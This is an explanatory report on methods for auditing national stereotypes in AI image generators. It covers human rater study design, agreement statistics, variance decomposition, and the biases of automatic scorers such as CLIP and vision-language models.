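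The candidate list is also weaker than SeeGULL because no human raters confirmed that people hold these stereotypes. For example, it includes "man" for all three nationalities, but the generator may overrepresent men regardless of nationality. The results for doctors suggest that naming a nationality can increase the share of men. In Stable Diffusion 3, men made up 78% of the images of doctors when the prompt named no nationality, 98% for Indian doctors and 100% for Iranian doctors. In the other two generators, men already made up 93% of doctors when the prompt named no nationality, which left little room for an increase.

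OASIS includes a second score, the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS), because a generator can match the true rate of an attribute while producing little variety. For example, it could reach 50% men by repeatedly drawing the same man and the same woman. WALS measures how much the images vary along an attribute, such as having a beard. It finds the main directions in which the images' CLIP representations differ, then calculates how closely these match the direction from "without a beard" to "with a beard", giving the largest differences the most weight. A higher score means more variety. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to produce little variety for all three nationalities, even for some attributes on which its stereotype scores were low.

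*OASIS Uncovers* also concludes, from three countries, that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with fewer internet users, perhaps because less of the training data comes from them. The table below averages the five published scores for each nationality, after correcting one subtraction error. The share of people online is based on assumed populations of about 1.4 billion, 130 million and 90 million.

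| Nationality | Internet users | Share of people online | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 881.3 million | 63% | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Mexican | 96.8 million | 74% | 33.3 | 9.2 | 31.8 |
| Iranian | 78.1 million | 87% | 47.4 | 55.1 | 30.7 |

Iranians score much higher than Indians in all three generators. But in FLUX.1, Mexicans average slightly higher than Iranians and have the highest single score (59.7 for moustaches, compared with 49.5 for Iranian beards). The difference between Mexicans and Indians in Stable Diffusion 3 is negligible. Even a perfect ordering of three countries would occur by chance one time in six.

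India has the most internet users because it has the most people, and ranking the countries by the share of people online instead reverses the order. The scores also come from different attributes for each nationality, and the assumed rate of 50% lowers three of the five Mexican scores. The claim may still be true, but testing it would require dozens of countries and the same attributes for each.

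### What lists and dimensions each miss

Scoring images against a list can show that sombreros or signs of poverty are common in images of one nationality, and a developer can then look for the cause. A low competence score is less specific because it does not show whether viewers were reacting to a hat, a dusty street or a slumped posture.

However, this method can only detect stereotypes that are on the list. The only visual stereotype of Finns that Holtermann and colleagues found in the list was the sauna, while images from Finnish prompts often showed snowy forests. ViSAGe narrowed the list further by requiring that every attribute be visible. Raters judged words such as "kind", "warm-hearted", "professional" and "unintelligent" hard or impossible to see, yet these are the sort of traits that warmth and competence scales measure. An image can still give viewers the impression that someone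 is unintelligent, and an audit using only ViSAGe's attributes would miss this.

Lists also make nationalities hard to compare. SeeGULL has 63 visible stereotypes for Australians and 46 for Mexicans, but only one each for Canadians, Ukrainians and about 28 other groups. A low count for Canadians might only mean that their list is short. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) calls the share of checklist items present in an image the Social Stereotype Index. A single total like this does not show which stereotypes appeared. Ratings of warmth and competence use the same items for every nationality, so they allow a direct comparison if the scale passes the tests of invariance.

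### Combining the two

Lists of stereotypes can be combined with psychological dimensions by placing each entry on those dimensions. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) did this computationally with StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes in text. African groups scored low on competence because the words for them included "poor" and "uneducated". Researchers can use the scores to compare these groups with others and the words to see why a group scored as it did.

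Davani and colleagues add labels for warmth, competence and offensiveness to entries from several lists. Assigning these labels takes judgement. For example, they label "violent", as a stereotype of Afghans, as low in warmth but high in competence, which makes sense only if competence includes assertiveness. "Vegetarian" fits neither dimension. A broader set of labels, such as the dimensions Nicolas and Caliskan used, would help, because "sombrero" could then go under appearance instead of being rated for warmth or competence.

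The labels apply to words, and an image can convey the same attribute differently. Davani and colleagues give the example of dusty streets, which signal poverty in pictures but rarely appear in written descriptions of it. A stronger design therefore has one panel check the images for listed attributes and another rate the same images for warmth and competence. The second panel should not see the list, because the list could influence their ratings.

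Suppose the first panel finds a sombrero in 60% of the images of Mexicans. The second panel gives those images an average competence score of 3.0 and the rest 3.6, so the overall average is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 3.24. If images of Canadians average 3.7, the gap is 0.46 points, but it falls to 0.1 when the auditor uses only the images of Mexicans without sombreros. Most of the gap is therefore associated with the sombrero. The hat may not be the cause, since the images that contain it may also show poorer surroundings. To find out, the auditor could remove the hat from some of the images, leave everything else unchanged and have new raters score both versions.

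## Collecting human ratings and accounting for who the raters are

If German raters give images from the prompt "a Turkish man" low scores for trustworthiness, the generator may have drawn the men with hard stares, or the raters may distrust Turks and mark down any picture of one. Both may affect the score. An auditor can separate the two effects by changing the national cues on a single face, having the same raters score photographs of real people, and hiding the prompt from the raters.

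### One face, two names

In *Facial attractiveness does not modify the perceived trustworthiness of ethnic minority men*, Hellyer (2024) asked 1,794 German citizens from a randomly recruited online panel to imagine that the man in a photograph had found their lost wallet, and to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to get it back. The cues varied across 16 versions, and each person saw only one. All the men wore the same clothes against the same background. Half of the versions used faces that earlier raters had found about as likely to be Turkish as German. Some participants saw these faces with the name Jonas and others with the name Mehmet, so any difference between these groups had to come from the name.

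Participants trusted Mehmet more than Jonas. Hellyer had predicted the opposite, and in Froehlich and Schulte's survey Germans reported that their society sees Turkish immigrants as less warm than Germans. In an exploratory analysis, the preference for Mehmet appeared only among the 79% of participants with more favourable views of immigration. The rest trusted the two men about equally. The favourable group may really have trusted Mehmet more, or they may have given the answer that seemed socially acceptable. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

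Raters' attitudes can hide a stereotype in the images or make one appear where there is none. If a generator makes Turkish men look shifty and well-meaning raters add half a point to the men's scores, the images may seem fair.

An auditor could use the same method on generated images by randomly assigning each image one of the two names. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

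| Prompt for the image | Shown as Jonas | Shown as Mehmet |
|---|---|---|
| "a German man" | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "a Turkish man" | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The difference down a column is the effect of the drawing, 0.3 points, and the difference across a row is the effect of the name, 0.2 points. Auditors who showed raters only German images labelled Jonas and Turkish images labelled Mehmet would find a gap of 0.5 points and attribute all of it to the generator. The method works best for images without obvious national signs, because a name that conflicts with those signs, such as Jonas for a man in a fez, would puzzle raters.

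### Real photographs as a baseline

Photographs show how the same raters respond to real people of each nationality. The auditor subtracts one gap from the other:

gap added by the generator = gap in generated images − gap in photographs

If German men score 0.7 points above Turkish men in generated images and 0.3 points above them in photographs, the generator has added 0.4 points to the gap.

Alvero and colleagues compared AI-generated faces with photographs of real people on three automatic measures of attractiveness. Generated faces from White prompts scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.17 standardised units higher than those from Black prompts. The corresponding gaps in the photographs were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.03. A constant bias toward White faces in the measures would have produced equal gaps in both sets.

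The comparison needs photographs of both groups. For every generator with enough rated images, human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. An auditor who compared generated Turks only with photographed Turks might conclude that the generator makes Turks look more attractive, and miss that it does so even more for Germans.

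Some photo collections already come with ratings. For the *Validation Study of the DeZIM Picture Database* (Veit, Ehmeir and colleagues, 2023), 1,394 people in Germany rated 195 portraits taken in public places in Berlin. DeZIM is a German research institute for integration and migration. Each participant answered one question, such as how likable, trustworthy, intelligent, dominant or modern the people looked, and most questions had about 78 raters.

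The researchers had sorted the portraits into four groups by appearance: Arab or Turkish, White, Black and East Asian. Average ratings of likability, trustworthiness and intelligence differed little between the groups. The Arab or Turkish group was rated the most likable, but it also had the most positive facial expressions, which may explain its rating. Women scored higher than men on all three traits. A baseline therefore has to match the generated images in gender and expression, and preferably in age and clothing.

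When participants assigned the portraits to groups, they labeled the Arab or Turkish portraits "Arab, Turkish" less than 60% of the time and "White" about one time in five. This may partly explain why the differences in trait ratings were small, since raters can't apply a stereotype of Turks to someone they don't think is Turkish.

Generated images probably contain more national cues than portrait photographs of people in Berlin wearing their everyday clothes. If so, they will bring out more of the raters' own stereotypes, and subtracting the photographs' ratings will not remove this extra effect. The effect belongs in the result because the generator added the cues, but it isn't a difference in how friendly or capable the faces look.

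The choice of photographs also affects the results. The DeZIM portraits show people in Berlin, but a prompt for "a Turkish man" may suggest someone in Turkey. Hellyer took some faces from the Bogazici Face Database, whose photographs show Turkish undergraduates and so don't represent Turkey's wider population.

### Hiding the prompt

Raters who see the prompt tend to judge it along with the picture. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from people who had rated generated images for harm. These raters were told to concentrate on the image, but many also assessed the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

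Some raters also mistook technical faults for content. One thought a distorted face indicated pain. If a generator produces more faults in faces from some countries, people from those countries could score lower on warmth for that reason alone. An auditor should count visible faults by nationality and repeat the analysis without the faulty images.

Hiding image labels does not fully blind raters if the questionnaire reveals what the study is testing. Dai and colleagues had twelve raters score images from stereotyped, neutral and opposite prompts, with the labels hidden and the order shuffled. But the rating form named the stereotype under test, so the raters knew what to look for. They were also student volunteers from the researchers' own group.

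Even when the prompt is hidden, raters can infer nationality from a flag or a sombrero in the image. Auditors can ask raters which nationality they thought they saw, but only after the trait ratings, because the question draws attention to nationality. Comparing raters who guessed "Turkish" with those who didn't provides weaker evidence than assigning names at random, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

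### Raters judging their own country

For *Back to the Communities*, published in October 2025, people from eight countries judged images of their own country made with Google's Gemini. The researchers generated 39 images for each country, three from each of 13 prompts, for a total of 312. One member of the research team from each country and two or three outside evaluators rated that country's images. The researchers recruited only 16 outside evaluators, 13 of them women, through convenience sampling.

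The raters found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and demeaning content in about half of those. Ugandan raters called 60% of their country's images demeaning, while Nigerian raters called only 3% of theirs demeaning. Swiss raters saw a stereotype in every image but found none demeaning.

These percentages cover all 39 images of a country, but only four of the 13 prompts named people as the main subject. The others asked for things such as breakfasts, landmarks, schools and popular transport. The 60% figure is therefore not the share of images of Ugandans that demeaned them. Ratings also varied by subject. Across the eight countries, raters found 15% of the breakfast images demeaning, while birthday parties had the highest rate of any subject.

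The gap between 60% and 3% also has two possible explanations. Gemini may have portrayed Uganda worse than Nigeria, or the Nigerian raters may have been harder to offend. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no group rated another country's images.

In five of the eight groups, including Mexico, Pakistan and Nigeria, raters repeatedly said that the clothes came from their culture but were too ornate or out of fashion. An outsider counting objects can't provide this information. Alsudais showed that traditional attire was common in generated images, but not whether people in those countries would find it exaggerated.

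### Kappa and alpha

Two people who answer yes or no at random will still agree on some images. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters decide which of 40 images are demeaning. Each labels 20 demeaning, and they agree on 30 of the 40 images, or 75%. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5.

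Now suppose the two raters each choose only four of the 40 images and give the same answer for 34, or 85%. Chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17. The raters agree more often than before, but mostly because both say no to nearly every image.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It allows for missing answers and can treat 4 and 5 on a rating scale as closer together than 1 and 5.

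alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. In *Back to the Communities*, alpha for the question about demeaning content was 0.09 in Uganda, 0.00 in Nigeria and −0.22 in South Korea. The Ugandan raters found many images demeaning but hardly agreed on which ones. In Nigeria, yes answers were so rare that alpha is not very informative.

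The Swiss group's alpha of 1.00 is the least informative result. All its members gave every image the same answer, so the expected disagreement is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, which is reported as 1 by convention. This value doesn't show that the raters could tell a demeaning image from a harmless one.

Average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree little, as the National Character Survey showed. An audit that reports average warmth should therefore give the reliability of the averages as well as alpha.

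### Perceived harm across 30 groups of raters

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited enough people through the online platform Prolific to compare groups of raters. Their dataset, DIVE, contains ratings by 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The raters fall into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs, and each pair received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

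Raters scored how harmful they found each pair, and how harmful others would find it, from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

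Ethnicity and gender mattered more than age, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for harm to self than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The groups differed less about harm to others, so auditors who ask only what other people would think may understate how much their raters disagree.

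DIVE's ratings measure perceived harm, not warmth or competence, so a picture of a cheerful but clumsy villager might score low on harm and still convey incompetence. Its ethnic categories are also too broad for an audit of nationality. For example, it counts people who chose "Middle Eastern" on Prolific as East Asian.

Overall agreement was 0.24, partly because of how the researchers chose the material. The prompt-image pairs came from a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, and the researchers favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Raters might agree more about ordinary portraits.

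Two related papers analyse the same data, so they add detail but don't independently confirm the results. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared the diverse raters with specialists trained in safety policy, five per image. For about 25% of the images, most specialists said "safe" while the diverse raters said "unsafe". The two groups disagreed most about bias. Training raters to follow a guideline may make them agree more with each other but remove judgements that an audit of stereotypes needs.

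Wang and colleagues tested whether people react more strongly because they see their own group. The gap between rated harm to self and rated harm to others was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for non-White than for White raters. Leaving out 350 sexual or gender-related pairs hardly changed the gender difference, and leaving out 200 pairs about race or nationality hardly changed the ethnic one. Groups of raters may therefore use a scale differently regardless of what the picture shows. An auditor who has Turkish and German raters score only images of Turks could mistake this general difference for a reaction to those images.

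### Splitting the variation in ratings

To separate these influences, an auditor can have raters from several countries score the same images. In this invented example, two Germans and two Turks rate the warmth of two images from 1 to 7.

| Rater | Image of a German man | Image of a Turkish man |
|---|---|---|
| German 1 | 7 | 4 |
| German 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Turk 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Turk 2 | 3 | 2 |

The overall average is 4, and four effects explain every score:

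- **Image.** The German man averages 5 and the Turkish man 3, so the image moves a score by 1 point up or down.
- **Rater's country.** German raters average 4.5 and Turkish raters 3.5, so this effect is 0.5 points.
- **Individual rater.** In each country, one rater averages 1 point above and the other 1 point below their compatriots' average.
- **Country × image.** The Germans see a gap of 3 points between the two men and the Turks see a gap of 1. Each differs from the average gap of 2, which moves a score by 0.5 points.

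For instance, the first German's score for the German man is 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 7. To get each effect's share of the variation, the auditor squares the effect and divides by the sum of the squares, which here is 1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.5. The image and the individual rater each account for 40% of the variation, and the other two effects account for 10% each.

In this example, both German raters see the same gap, as do both Turkish raters. Real people also react to particular images in their own ways, and they are inconsistent. Each person therefore has to rate each image twice, so that real differences in view, which recur, can be separated from noise, which does not.

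*Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) splits the variation this way in 2.6 million ratings of 120 photographed faces. The 11,481 raters came from 45 countries, and each scored every face twice on one of 13 traits, such as trustworthy, caring or intelligent.

| Source of variation | Invented example | Hester and colleagues |
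|---|---|---|
| Image or face | 40% | 10.0% |
| Individual rater | 40% | 29.1% |
| Rater's country or region | 10% | 2.1% |
| Country or region × image | 10% | 1.1% |
| Individual rater × image | 0% | 15.6% |
| Noise and anything else | 0% | About 42% |

Individuals differed far more than countries did, so three people cannot represent a nation. With these figures, the average score for a face has a reliability of 10 / (10 + 57.7 / n), where n is the number of raters and 57.7 is the sum of the last two rows. The formula assumes that the same people rate every face, so strict and lenient raters affect all faces equally. The reliability is 0.34 for three raters, 0.63 for ten and 0.84 for thirty.

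An audit can't ignore raters' countries just because their share is small. Adding raters from the same country averages out personal taste and noise, but not a reaction that the whole country shares. With many raters, the main comparison is therefore between the 1.1% for country × image and the 10% for the face itself. The photographs also showed neutral faces without national dress or surroundings. Raters from different countries could disagree more about generated images that include these cues, though nobody appears to have measured this.

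Someone who rates many pictures of German and Turkish men may guess the purpose of the study. Hellyer showed each participant one picture, partly to conceal that purpose. An auditor could use a large sample, with one picture per participant, for the experiment with names, and a smaller panel that rates many pictures to separate the sources of variation in the ratings.

### When disagreement is the finding

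Disagreement among raters is probably noise if they change their answers when an image reappears, or if they disagree mostly about distorted images or traits that a picture can't show. More raters, clearer images or better questionnaire items will reduce this noise.

Disagreement among raters may be a finding if each person's answers are consistent over repeated ratings and the group divides along lines that make sense. In the Swiss group of *Back to the Communities*, the only Swiss German gave low coherence ratings to images that showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, while the French-speaking raters didn't notice the mistake. Averaging their ratings would have hidden the most informed judgement. In the Nigerian group, the only woman found images demeaning that the two men accepted. She was also the only member still living in Nigeria, so her gender, residence or personal taste could explain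 the difference, and a group of three is too small to show which.

With larger samples, researchers can test whether raters from the same group agree more with each other than with everyone else. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with all other raters, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other. The value was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.39 for raters aged 18 to 27, and both results remained statistically significant after correction for testing many groups. The study also simulated panels that gave five ratings per image. Of the 450 prompt-image pairs about bias, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would probably have passed.

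A pattern between countries still needs the test of measurement invariance.

### Whose ratings to report

Participants in the workshops behind *Back to the Communities* argued that members of a culture should judge how images portray it. They can tell everyday clothes from costume, and they bear the consequences of a demeaning picture. But members of a culture don't always agree. Irish raters living abroad objected more to images of people drinking Guinness than those in Ireland did, because the images recalled slights they had experienced as emigrants. People may also favor their own nation, as some did in the European survey by Cuddy and colleagues.

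An audit of national stereotypes often aims to find out what outsiders would conclude from images of foreigners, since they are a likely audience for such images. Their lack of local knowledge is then part of what the audit measures, but it is a weakness when they are asked whether a picture is accurate. According to *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), people from a region tend to point to realistic features as representative of it, while people elsewhere often point to unique, exaggerated ones. Outsiders alone might therefore give clichéd images high ratings. The paper recommends including both groups.

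For warmth and competence, the best-supported choice is to have both groups rate the same images and to report each group's ratings separately. Questions about accuracy and demeaning content should go mainly to members of the group shown, including people of different ages and regions and some who live abroad.

An audit also needs to define "outsiders", because Germans and Japanese may hold different stereotypes of Turks. ViSAGe's results partly reflect what its US-based annotators recognise. An audit should report how many raters it used, how they were recruited, and their countries, ages and genders. If it also asks them a few questions about immigration after the ratings, as Hellyer's survey did, it can check whether the gap between nationalities depends on the raters' attitudes.

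## Scoring images automatically

Human ratings are expensive. An audit with 540 images per generator and thirty raters per image needs 16,200 answers per generator to one question such as "How friendly does this person look?", and a scale with six items for warmth and six for competence needs twelve times as many. Software can score the same number of images in minutes and repeat the work whenever a developer releases a new version of a generator. It can replace human raters only if its scores agree with theirs, and agree about equally well for every nationality.

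### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. During training on captioned images from the web, the networks learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. To compare an image with a text, researchers scale both embeddings to length 1, multiply them number by number and add up the results. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

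In practice the values fall in a narrow range. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic faces with prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person". Across all the positive traits, the average similarity was 0.241 for Asian faces, 0.236 for White faces and 0.232 for Black faces. Only differences between images can be interpreted, so a similarity of 0.24 doesn't mean that someone looks 24% friendly. Even these differences can mislead, because some groups differed when the prompt mentioned no trait. For "a photo of a person", Asian women had the highest similarity and Black men the lowest.

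### Turning phrases into a warmth score

INCLUDE-BENCH, the disability benchmark presented in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, uses CLIP to score images on the two dimensions of the SCM. The warmth phrases include words such as "trustworthy" and "friendly" at one end and "cold" and "selfish" at the other. For competence, the ends include "confident" and "smart", and "lazy" and "ignorant". The calculation is the same for both dimensions:

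warmth direction = (average of warm phrases − average of cold phrases) / length of this difference

warmth score = image embedding · warmth direction

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two embeddings and adding the products. In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers and hasn't been scaled to length 1.

1. "Friendly" is at (0.8, 0.5) and "trustworthy" at (0.6, 0.7), so the warm phrases average (0.7, 0.6).
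2. "Cold" is at (0.5, 0.1) and "selfish" at (0.3, 0.3), so the cold phrases average (0.4, 0.2).
3. The difference is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the warmth direction is (0.6, 0.8).
4. An image at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. An image at (0.7, 0.2) scores 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58.

The first image scores 0.12 higher on warmth, but zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a positive score doesn't show that a person looks warm.

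If CLIP scores one group's faces as more similar to every text about a person, subtracting the cold phrases cancels the extra similarity, because it appears in both averages. However, when Hausladen and colleagues compared the adjectives with each other in CLIP, positive and negative words for agency or communion were about as similar to each other as words from the same end. The warmth direction is then a small difference between two nearby points, and accidental features of the chosen words, such as their formality, could influence it. An auditor can check the direction by building it from half of the phrases and testing whether it places the other half at the correct ends.

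INCLUDE-BENCH applied the score to 119,680 images from 17 generators, after cropping each image to the largest person in it. Images from prompts for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" people scored lowest on both warmth and competence. Prompts that described people doing something raised competence scores the most.

The low warmth scores are surprising, because survey respondents usually rate disabled people higher on warmth than on competence. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* points out that implicit tests show negative associations on both dimensions, which would fit the CLIP scores. But if scores count as realistic when they match either the surveys or the implicit tests, almost any result will seem realistic. Low scores on both dimensions could also mean that CLIP's two directions measure much the same thing, as human ratings of warmth and competence often do when they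 mostly reflect liking. Human ratings of the same images could settle the question, but the benchmark has none.

Cropping removes backgrounds such as a dusty street or a run-down clinic but leaves the clothes, so an auditor studying nationality should also score the full images.

### The Implicit Association Test and its namesakes

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people use two keys to sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words, and in another the pairings switch. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Other versions replace flowers and insects with social groups, or test stereotypes that link men with careers and women with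 family.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to word embeddings, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. Their version measures whether "rose" is closer to pleasant words than "wasp" is. In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to image generators. For each concept, they generated three sets of images with Stable Diffusion 2.1: one from a neutral prompt, such as "a person studying science", one from a version that named a man, and one from a version that named a woman. They then used CLIP's image network to measure which of the two gendered sets the neutral images resembled more.

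association of an image = average similarity to the "male" images − average similarity to the "female" images

d = (average association for science − average association for arts) / pooled standard deviation

If the science images average 0.05, the arts images average 0.03 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.04, then d = 0.5, a medium effect by the usual convention. The table shows all eight tests. A positive d means the first concept was closer to "pleasant" or "male" than the second was.

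| Concepts compared | Attributes | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | Below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Light and dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Straight and gay people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
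| Judaism and Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Science and arts | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Careers and family | Male, female | 0.64 | Below 0.001 |

Four of the eight results are statistically significant, and one of those links dark skin with pleasant images. None of the tests concerns nationality.

Three students per set of concepts also chose which attribute better fitted each of 20 neutral images. Their choices agreed moderately with the machine scores (Kendall's tau 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check covered flowers, insects, instruments, weapons and the two gender tests, but not skin colour, sexuality, religion or names. The students chose "male" for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images, a wider gap than the 75% and 40% for careers and family. But T2IAT's machine scores showed almost no effect for science and arts and a clear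 one for careers and family.

Psychologists disagree about the validity of the human Implicit Association Test (IAT). A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour or judgements. A 2013 meta-analysis by Frederick Oswald and colleagues, limited to studies of race and ethnicity, found an average of about 0.15. Critics add that a person's scores often change between sessions and may reflect knowledge of a common stereotype instead of a personal attitude. Supporters reply that even small correlations matter across many decisions.

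None of this evidence applies to T2IAT, which has no participants and measures no reaction times. Its score depends on how similar two sets of pictures are, as measured by CLIP. This similarity may or may not correspond to anything viewers notice, and the test's name is not evidence that it does.

T2IAT also tries to measure whether the generator exaggerates a bias already present in the prompt. For "computer programmer", the association with men rose from −0.004 in CLIP's embedding of the text to 0.019 in the images. But *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's text and image networks have different biases. For example, the test for gender and science was significant for text but not for images. An increase from prompt to image could therefore come from switching between the two networks, even if the generator added no bias.

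### What CLIP responds to in a face

Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces. They made six versions of each of 100 invented identities, a man and a woman for each of three races (Asian, Black and White). They then varied each version's age, smile, lighting and head position, one at a time. The text prompts used adjectives from the SCM, six for warmth and six for competence, and another set from the ABC model. Because two images could differ in only one attribute, any difference in their CLIP scores had to come from that attribute, apart from small side effects such as slight differences in brightness.

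Race, gender and age affected the scores about as much as smile, lighting and pose did. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about the same effect as age. Switching to a different face from the same demographic group changed the scores most, so scores from a few images per nationality would mostly reflect which faces the generator happened to draw.

Lighting and pose raised or lowered a face's similarity to positive and negative words together, so subtracting one similarity from the other removes much of their effect. Smiling moved similarity to high-agency and low-agency words in opposite directions (correlation −0.99), so subtracting increases its effect. The effect of smiling also differed by group. Of the six groups, Black women had the lowest similarity to competence words at the lowest level of smiling and the highest similarity at the highest level.

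If a generator shows Italians smiling more than Finns, the Italians' higher warmth score may come entirely from the smiles. The smiling is still a difference in portrayal, so the auditor shouldn't simply remove its effect. Reporting the warmth gap both for all images and for images with similar expressions would show how much of the gap comes from smiling.

The study calls CLIP's judgements human-like, mainly because smiling made faces more similar to positive words. The evidence for this is limited. Some effects of age differed from those in human studies, and the researchers compared CLIP with published findings instead of having people rate the same faces for warmth and competence. The faces also came from only three broad racial groups, and the results apply to only one version of CLIP.

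### When the scorer supplies the stereotype

Automatic scores, like human ratings, can reflect the scorer's own stereotypes as well as the images. CLIP is also likely to share some biases with the model it is checking, because CLIP and most image generators learned from similar web data, and some generators use a version of CLIP to process the prompt.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion to their training data. They labelled almost 200 million pictures of people in LAION-400M, a collection of web images with captions. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor", they calculated the share of accompanying images that showed women. These shares predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in gender bias in a CLIP model trained on this collection, and 63% to 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion trained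 on similar data. If CLIP and Stable Diffusion both associate sailors with men because of similar training data, their agreement is not independent evidence.

The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people appeared with each word. However, people perceived as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the whole collection. A scorer trained on these captions could learn to rate Middle Eastern faces as less trustworthy, although Girrbach and colleagues didn't test this.

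*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) tested scorers using SCM and ABC prompts with sets of faces that differed mainly in race and gender. Two scorers trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White faces highest even for negative words such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which scores an image by the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows a given text, ranked White faces highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

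These two patterns affect a warmth score differently. Suppose a scorer adds 0.1 to White faces' scores for both "honest" and "dishonest". The difference between the two scores stays the same, so the bias cancels out. If it instead adds 0.1 for "honest" and subtracts 0.1 for "dishonest", it creates a gap of 0.2 between faces that differ only in race.

Attractiveness can have a similar effect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that models trained on human preferences tend to give attractive faces higher scores. Generated faces of some nationalities are less attractive on average, as Alvero and colleagues found for Nigerians, so such a model could rate those faces lower for reasons unrelated to warmth or competence.

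### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models can answer questions about an image, so an auditor can give them the same questionnaire as human raters. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested five such models with a benchmark called GRAS. They showed each model 5,010 photographs of real people and asked questions about the person shown. The questions covered 50 positive and 50 negative traits, chosen because a photograph can't reveal them. Each question had five wordings, including "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?". They recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes".

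The GRAS Bias Score is the number of traits, out of 100, for which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. The five models scored between 98 and 100. These scores don't show how large the differences are, because with thousands of photographs even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

A trait also counts if only one of the five wordings gives a significant result. With a 5% error rate and independent results, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%, so an unbiased model would score about 23, not zero. Results for different wordings are probably correlated, which would put the score between 5 and 23.

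For Middle Eastern faces, all five models gave above-average probabilities of "yes" on at least 88% of the negative traits, under at least one wording. For East Asian faces, the figure was between 0% and 18%. Facial expression, which the researchers had no labels for, may explain part of the difference. If it doesn't, an audit using these models could find that a generator makes Iranians look dishonest when the models would rate photographs of real Iranians much the same way.

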